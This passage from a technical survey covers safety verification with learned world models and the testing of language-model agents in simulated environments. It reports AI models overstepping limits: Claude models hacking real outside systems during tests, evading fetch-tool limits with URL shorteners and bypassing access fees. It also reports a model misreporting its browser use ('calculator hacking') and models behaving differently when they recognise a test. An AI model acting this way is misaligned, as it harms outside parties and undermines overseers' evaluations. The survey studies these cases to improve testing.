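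Their verifier passes a set of states through the image network, the controller and the equations. It calculates the effect of the networks' linear parts exactly and encloses the effect of the rest in a slightly larger set. These enlargements accumulate as well, so the researchers divided each starting region into thousands of small cells and checked each one separately.

To account for model error, they ran the system with the original camera and with the image network from the same starting states, and recorded the largest distance between the two runs. They then used conformal prediction to get a 95% bound from these distances. The distances already include the accumulated error, so they enlarged only the final set.

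| Task | 95% error bound | Successful cells proved without the bound | Successful cells proved with the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |
| MountainCar (driving up a hill) | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum (swinging a pendulum upright) | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |

The verifier never approved a cell in which a test run failed. For CartPole, though, the pole has to end within 12° of upright, and the bound of 0.093 radians (5.3°) takes up nearly half of that. The verifier therefore has to show that the simulated pole ends within 6.7° of upright.

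The 95% also applies to the starting region as a whole. CartPole has 3,600 cells, so the model could be wrong throughout 180 of them without violating the guarantee, and an approved cell might be one of the 180. The "real" system in these tests was a conventional simulation. A later version of the paper limits its certificates to the simulated loop and leaves extending them to the real system for future work.

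Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, criticise using one fixed image per state, because a proof then covers no variation in what the camera sees. Their network also takes physical conditions such as lighting as inputs, and the verifier covers a range of values for each. They tested it on a car that has to brake before an obstacle, dividing distance and speed into 10,000 cells. With colour images, they proved 4,677 cells safe, found failures in 3,498 and left 1,825 undecided, almost all of which they had not yet analysed. This took 550 hours on a graphics processor. With greyscale images and an older image generator, they decided every cell in 1,043 hours.

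The images were 32 by 32 pixels and came from a driving simulator. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". The warehouse company's simulator is a much harder case because it generates full camera frames, learned the motion as well as the images, and has no coordinates in which a verifier could define a collision.

### Latent safety filters

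A different approach looks for unsafe states in the compressed latent space of a world model. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, first train a classifier $\ell(z)$ that is negative when the latent state $z$ shows a failure. They then look for a function that satisfies

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V\big(\hat f(z,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

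If $V(z)$ is negative, the robot has already failed or will fail whatever it does next. A safety filter calculates $V$ while the robot is running and overrides the controller when the value gets too low. Because reinforcement learning gives only an approximation of $V$, this doesn't prove the robot safe, even inside the model.

The filter works well where the data are good. On a simulated car with a known correct answer, it misclassified only 1.4% of unsafe states as safe. It also kept the car safe from 240 of the 250 starting states tested, all of which allowed a safe outcome. In a simulated task of lifting a block from between two others, a block fell in 36% of runs without the filter and 20% with it. A real robot arm with a deliberately poor controller spilled sweets from an open bag in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it.

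Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfect solution would give an assurance only with respect to the training data. When they removed all right turns from the car's data, the filter labelled states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. That error is cautious, but *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which a world model's optimism bias makes the filter overconfident and it intervenes too late. UNISafe guards against this by treating uncertain states as failures. The method in *When World Models Lie* instead compares each prediction with the next real observation and makes the filter more cautious as the errors grow. This adaptive form of conformal prediction controls the share of errors over time. That is weaker than a guarantee for each run, because the errors could all fall in the seconds before a collision.

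The latent state may also lack the information that safety depends on. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can have the same latent state, so the filter must treat them alike. Of the three designs it compares, the one with a separate encoder trained only on safety labels refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals. An encoder still can't recover information that the camera didn't record. In hardware experiments, *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) found some latent states that didn't reveal whether the robot was currently safe, and others that revealed a failure only after it had happened.

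### Calibrated safety prediction

In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) predict the probability that a system will be safe a certain number of frames later. They group similar predictions and use conformal prediction to bound the error of each group's average. With a target of 95%, the bounds held for 96.2% of cases with a simulated racing car (average bound 0.092), 96.1% with CartPole (0.041) and 98.5% with a small physical car (0.063).

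The bounds have good coverage but are wide. If the racing-car predictor gives a 97% chance of staying on the track, the true chance could be anywhere from about 88% to 100%. That range may be precise enough for warning a driver, but it can't support a claim about a 1% failure rate.

The coverage figures also come from test data collected under the same conditions as the calibration data. In a separate test, the network that judges whether the racing car is safe misclassified 0.4% of unsafe situations as safe on normal images, but 53% on heavily distorted images generated by the world model. Mao and colleagues then adjusted the network during use, without new labels, so that its outputs were consistent across several altered copies of each image. This reduced the share to 7%, still 17 times the rate on normal images.

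### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose quantitative guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general. A guaranteed safe system would need a world model that describes the effects of its actions, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows how well the system meets the specification in the world model. A proof covers every situation in the model, including those nobody has tested. Outsiders could also inspect the specification and the world model without understanding the AI system itself.

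A safety guarantee proved using a learned world model is no better than the model. If a warehouse model contains no forklifts, a verifier can correctly prove that the robot never hits one in the model, even if the real warehouse has them. More computation or a better verifier would not reveal the mistake.

The proposal's definition partly addresses this problem. The world model doesn't have to be complete, but it should cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of what could happen. It can therefore be inaccurate as long as its errors make that range too wide rather than too narrow.

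This answer is convincing when physics limits what can happen. Suppose the warehouse robot can always see a person at a blind corner from at least 1.5 metres away, reacts within 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared or more. At 2 metres per second, it stops within $0.2\times2+2^2/(2\times2)=1.4$ metres. The company doesn't need to predict whether anyone will step out, because the model can include the possibility that a person appears at any moment and stands still. The proof depends on the sight line, the reaction time and the brakes, which engineers can measure. If dust halves the braking force, the robot needs 2.4 metres to stop and the guarantee no longer holds.

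The qualification "where feasible" matters much more for an AI agent that writes software or negotiates with people. There is no physical limit, like a stopping distance, on what a persuasive message might lead its reader to do. A model that allowed for every possible reaction would rule out almost any action, while a narrower model would again depend on someone's predictions.

Research on verifiable world models was still at an early stage in 2026. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes research on agents that would learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error of such a simplification. The braking proofs by Akinwande and colleagues are much narrower than this proposal, covering one car, one stationary obstacle and two state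 variables. Faster verifiers would extend proofs to larger models, but someone would still have to show that the model includes relevant hazards, such as a forklift.

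## Testing language-model agents in simulated environments

Many AI agents work with databases, websites and people. To test such an agent, evaluators often use other language models to simulate everything it deals with. Suppose the warehouse company also wants an agent that answers customers' messages and changes their orders. In the test, one model plays the customer and writes a complaint. The agent responds with a command, such as cancelling order 512. The test has no real database, so no order changes. Instead, another model uses the database's documentation and the conversation so far to write what the database would return. The agent continues from that text, and at the end a judge labels the transcript as safe or failed.

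### Why evaluators avoid the live internet

Agents have done damage during tests that gave them access to real systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left internet access on. According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in these tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet.

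Claude also took unintended actions during tasks unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) groups these cases into four kinds: Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used URL shorteners to evade the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

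Some tests would be harmful to run on real systems even if the agent behaved perfectly. *SafeSearch* (2025), which tests agents that search the web, simulates unreliable search results because manipulating a real search engine's rankings could harm its other users.

### ToolEmu

Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 with ToolEmu, which used GPT-4 to simulate the tools. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that ToolEmu has 311 tools in 36 toolkits and 144 test cases in nine categories of risk. The toolkits covered bank accounts, patient records, door locks and traffic control. According to *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), the users' instructions were harmless but left out something important, so an agent could cause harm by acting on a wrong guess. A simulated test took about 15 minutes, compared with about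 8 hours for one in a real sandbox (an isolated copy of the software).

Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu reported to be realistic. The 2026 survey calls the other 31.2% a false positive rate, which is misleading because it is a share of the reported failures, whereas the false-alarm rate $f$ in the warehouse calculations is a share of the harmless runs. If 200 of 1,000 runs end in a reported failure and 62 of those are unrealistic, $f$ is at least 62 in 862, or about 7%. It is higher if some of the other 800 runs should have counted as failures.

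People checked only the reported failures, so the failure sensitivity $s$ is also unknown. Other failures may have gone unreported because GPT-4 returned unrealistically harmless results. In the example, the real failure rate is therefore at least 13.8%, but the check gives no upper limit.

### Petri and trained environment models

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates the choice of scene as well. An "auditor" model writes the tested model's standing instructions, the user's messages, the tools and their outputs. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI used it as a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenes more realistic, along with 70 scenarios.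 In May 2026, Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

Petri's simulated scenes are still easy to tell from real use. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how often a Petri transcript was judged to be the real one when compared with a transcript from actual use. A perfect imitation would score 50%. Petri scored 4.6% at first and 32.8% when the auditor was given real standing instructions, tool definitions and code. The rate at which the tested models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. Realism may not matter much for this kind of cheating, or the transcripts may still not be realistic enough for a difference to appear.

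ToolEmu and Petri use general language models as simulators, whereas *Qwen-AgentWorld* trains one specifically to simulate environments. This training should make the output format more accurate, but it brings back the action-coverage gap. If no agent in the training recordings deleted a customer's account, the model has to invent what happens when one does.

### Customers who are too helpful

The best evidence about simulated people comes from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves the customers of an airline and an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer, and a program checks whether the database ends up in the expected state. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in all 165 tasks, then compared them with 31 simulated users, using the same agent throughout.

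The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. The transcripts suggest that the gap came from differences in how the users behaved. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once. When something went wrong, they complained less than people did and more often suggested another approach.

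Telling the simulator to behave more like a person does not reliably fix its errors. In a trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini instructions based on their findings. Some of its behavior became more like people's, but the gap between simulated and real success rates widened from 18 to 29 percentage points.

The choice of simulator matters as well. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept the agent fixed and changed only the model playing the shop's customers, which moved the success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks, sorted into six levels of difficulty, and calculated

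$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_i w_i\,\big|s_i^{\text{human}}-s_i^{\text{sim}}\big|,$$

where $s_i$ is the success rate at level $i$ and $w_i$ is that level's share of the human conversations. For Americans, the average gap was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, while on one group of medium tasks the rates were 60% and 39%.

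These gaps for single levels are less certain than they look, because the researchers sorted the tasks by the same five simulated runs that they then compared with people. If the agent completes a task 10% of the time, it has a 59% chance of failing all five runs, which would put the task in the "0%" group. Each level also has only three tasks.

The differences between groups of people are more reliable, because the simulated side of the comparison is the same for every group. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gaps from the simulated results were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively, so one simulated customer can't represent both groups.

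Simulated users may also be too careful for safety tests. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that simulated users often over-applied security rules. Some disclosed less when they had explicit control over their data, whereas real people disclose more. If the warehouse company's agent wrongly asked for a card number, a simulated customer might refuse where a real one would send it, and the test would miss the leak.

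### Simulated tools compared with recorded ones

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared simulated tool outputs with real ones. They started from about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. A newer model took over partway through a session, and GPT-5.4 wrote the tool outputs. A second copy of GPT-5.4 then saw the real and the simulated continuation in random order and had to pick the real one.

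At first, the simulated continuation passed as real in 11.6% of comparisons. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their outputs, and read-only access to network services. With all four, the share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from a perfect imitation.

That is a remarkable improvement, but the figure probably makes the simulator look better than it is. The team spent eight rounds tuning the instructions of both the simulator and the model that had to detect it, and since both were GPT-5.4, they may have overlooked the same errors. The original session also helps less when the new agent acts very differently from the old one. More reassuringly, when GPT-5.4 continued its own old sessions with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had in reality.

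In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had GPT-5.4 write the next response, and used the results to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release. Their least accurate prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model does arithmetic with its browser tool while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

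The researchers then separated two possible causes. They reran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations to measure the error due to the test environment, then swapped in the older model's conversations to measure the error due to outdated starting points. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was a technical difference between the test set-up and the live product, which they have since fixed. Still, a fairly ordinary mismatch had hidden about 95% of one kind of misbehaviour.

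### A worked comparison

The warehouse company has 1,000 recorded database commands from its old order agent, along with their real outputs. For each command, an engineer gives the simulator the conversation up to that point and has it write its own output, hiding the recorded one so the simulator can't copy it. The engineer then checks whether the two outputs agree on whether the command succeeded, since comparing them word for word would be pointless.

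| | Simulator returns an error | Simulator reports success |
|---|---|---|
| Database returned an error | 12 | 48 |
| Database reported success | 5 | 935 |

The two agree on 94.7% of commands, which sounds good. But the simulator reproduces only 12 of the 60 real errors, and Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often induce misbehaviour. Suppose the agent gives the customer a false confirmation after 10% of errors and 0.1% of successes. The real rate of false confirmations per command is

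$$0.06\times10\%+0.94\times0.1\%\approx0.69\%,$$

while in simulation it is $0.017\times10\%+0.983\times0.1\%\approx0.27\%$.

A test in which a model picks the real output could miss this problem. When the two outputs match, the model guesses and is wrong half the time. When they differ, it may well choose the one that shows the command succeeding, because most commands succeed. The model would then mistake the simulated output for the real one in $(947\times0.5+48)/1{,}000$, or 52%, of comparisons. The company can fix this particular fault by having a program insert errors at the recorded rate.

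The engineer also has to check that the simulator keeps track of earlier changes, which testing single commands doesn't reveal. After the agent cancels order 512, a later search should show it as cancelled. If the simulator gets this wrong in 7% of such searches, and each session contains ten, about half of all sessions will include a contradiction. An agent that cancels the order a second time may be reacting sensibly to a faulty simulator. The engineer can avoid the problem by keeping the orders in a small real database and using the language model only to word the responses.

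### When the tested model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classed 98.9–100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The tests are therefore recognisable from complete transcripts, but this doesn't show that the tested model recognised them at the time. Explicit reasoning about being tested was rarer, appearing in 1.2–26.8% of runs in two groups of alignment evaluations and in 0.018% of real conversations. For conversations continued from real ones, every measure of recognition was within a factor of 2.6 of its value in real use.

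Models that recognise a test don't consistently behave better or worse. In Claude models, reducing recognition has increased misaligned behaviour, according to Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models). In some other models, lower recognition has accompanied less worrying behaviour. Some failures also can't be explained by a model believing it is in a simulation. When Anthropic edited the transcript of one hacking incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but still attacked. Evaluators therefore can't use a standard factor to correct a failure rate for recognition, and should report how recognisable the test was alongside the rate.

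### Which earlier methods still work

Paired trials work well with tools, because a recorded session supplies both the starting point and the real outcome. They are harder with customers, because a person can't repeat the same conversation with a second agent. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain, and reporting whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

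Correcting for the judge's errors is just as necessary here as for robots. In the same study, people considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's program marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. But people's opinions may not be the right reference either, because a customer may be happy with a refund that the company's rules forbid. The company therefore has to decide what counts as a failure before it measures $s$ and $f$.

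A validity envelope is easier to enforce here than in a video model. The company can list the tools, commands, session lengths and customer languages it has checked, and a program can stop the run when the agent issues a command that isn't on the list. The outcomes of stopped runs are still unknown, as they are for robots.

Methods based on distances between states don't carry over to text. "Order 512 cancelled" and "Order 521 cancelled" are almost the same text, but the second may mean that the wrong customer loses an order, while a completely reworded message may change nothing. Text has no equivalent of a one-centimetre error that grows by a factor $K$ at each step, and a verifier has no margin by which to enlarge a set of reachable states. Engineers have to count wrong facts and wrong outcomes instead.

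There is also no fixed physical reference, because websites and customers change without notice. A measured braking distance, by contrast, remains valid as long as the robot and the floor stay the same. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during one model's time in use than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. The company should therefore keep collecting new recordings. It also needs a baseline for how much people differ from one another. Zhou and colleagues found that, on a 100-point scale of similarity to human users, separate groups of people scored 92.7 and the best simulator scored 76.0.

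### What a simulation-only test leaves unchecked

A server simulated by a language model has only the flaws that the model writes into it. Claude, for example, used URL shorteners to disguise the addresses of forbidden pages. A simulator working from the fetch tool's documentation would probably return "access denied" for such a page anyway, so the loophole would never appear. A simulation also doesn't test the real permissions, network barriers and monitoring that are supposed to contain the agent. In the four hacking incidents, the barrier to the internet was missing.

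A simulated test ends too soon for many consequences of an agent's actions to appear. For example, it may end before someone replies angrily to a message the agent sent to the wrong person, or before someone needs a deleted file a week later. Real consequences like these could reveal harm that the judge didn't recognise and change what the agent does next.

*SafeSearch* treats its simulated failure rates as a measure of how susceptible an agent is, rather than an estimate of how often it will fail in use. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), another framework for testing agents in simulation, proposes making the tests more realistic in stages. Evaluators would first add uncertainty and tool failures to the simulator, then use test copies of real applications, and finally run the agent in a limited real workflow where a person approves every action that could do harm.

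The warehouse company could do the last of these by letting its agent propose changes to real orders while an employee approves or rejects each one. Every session would be a reference trial with a real customer and database. If 299 randomly chosen sessions contained no harmful proposals, that would support a claim that fewer than 1% of sessions contain one. This depends on the employee recognising harmful proposals, and they may stop reading closely after a few hundred harmless ones.
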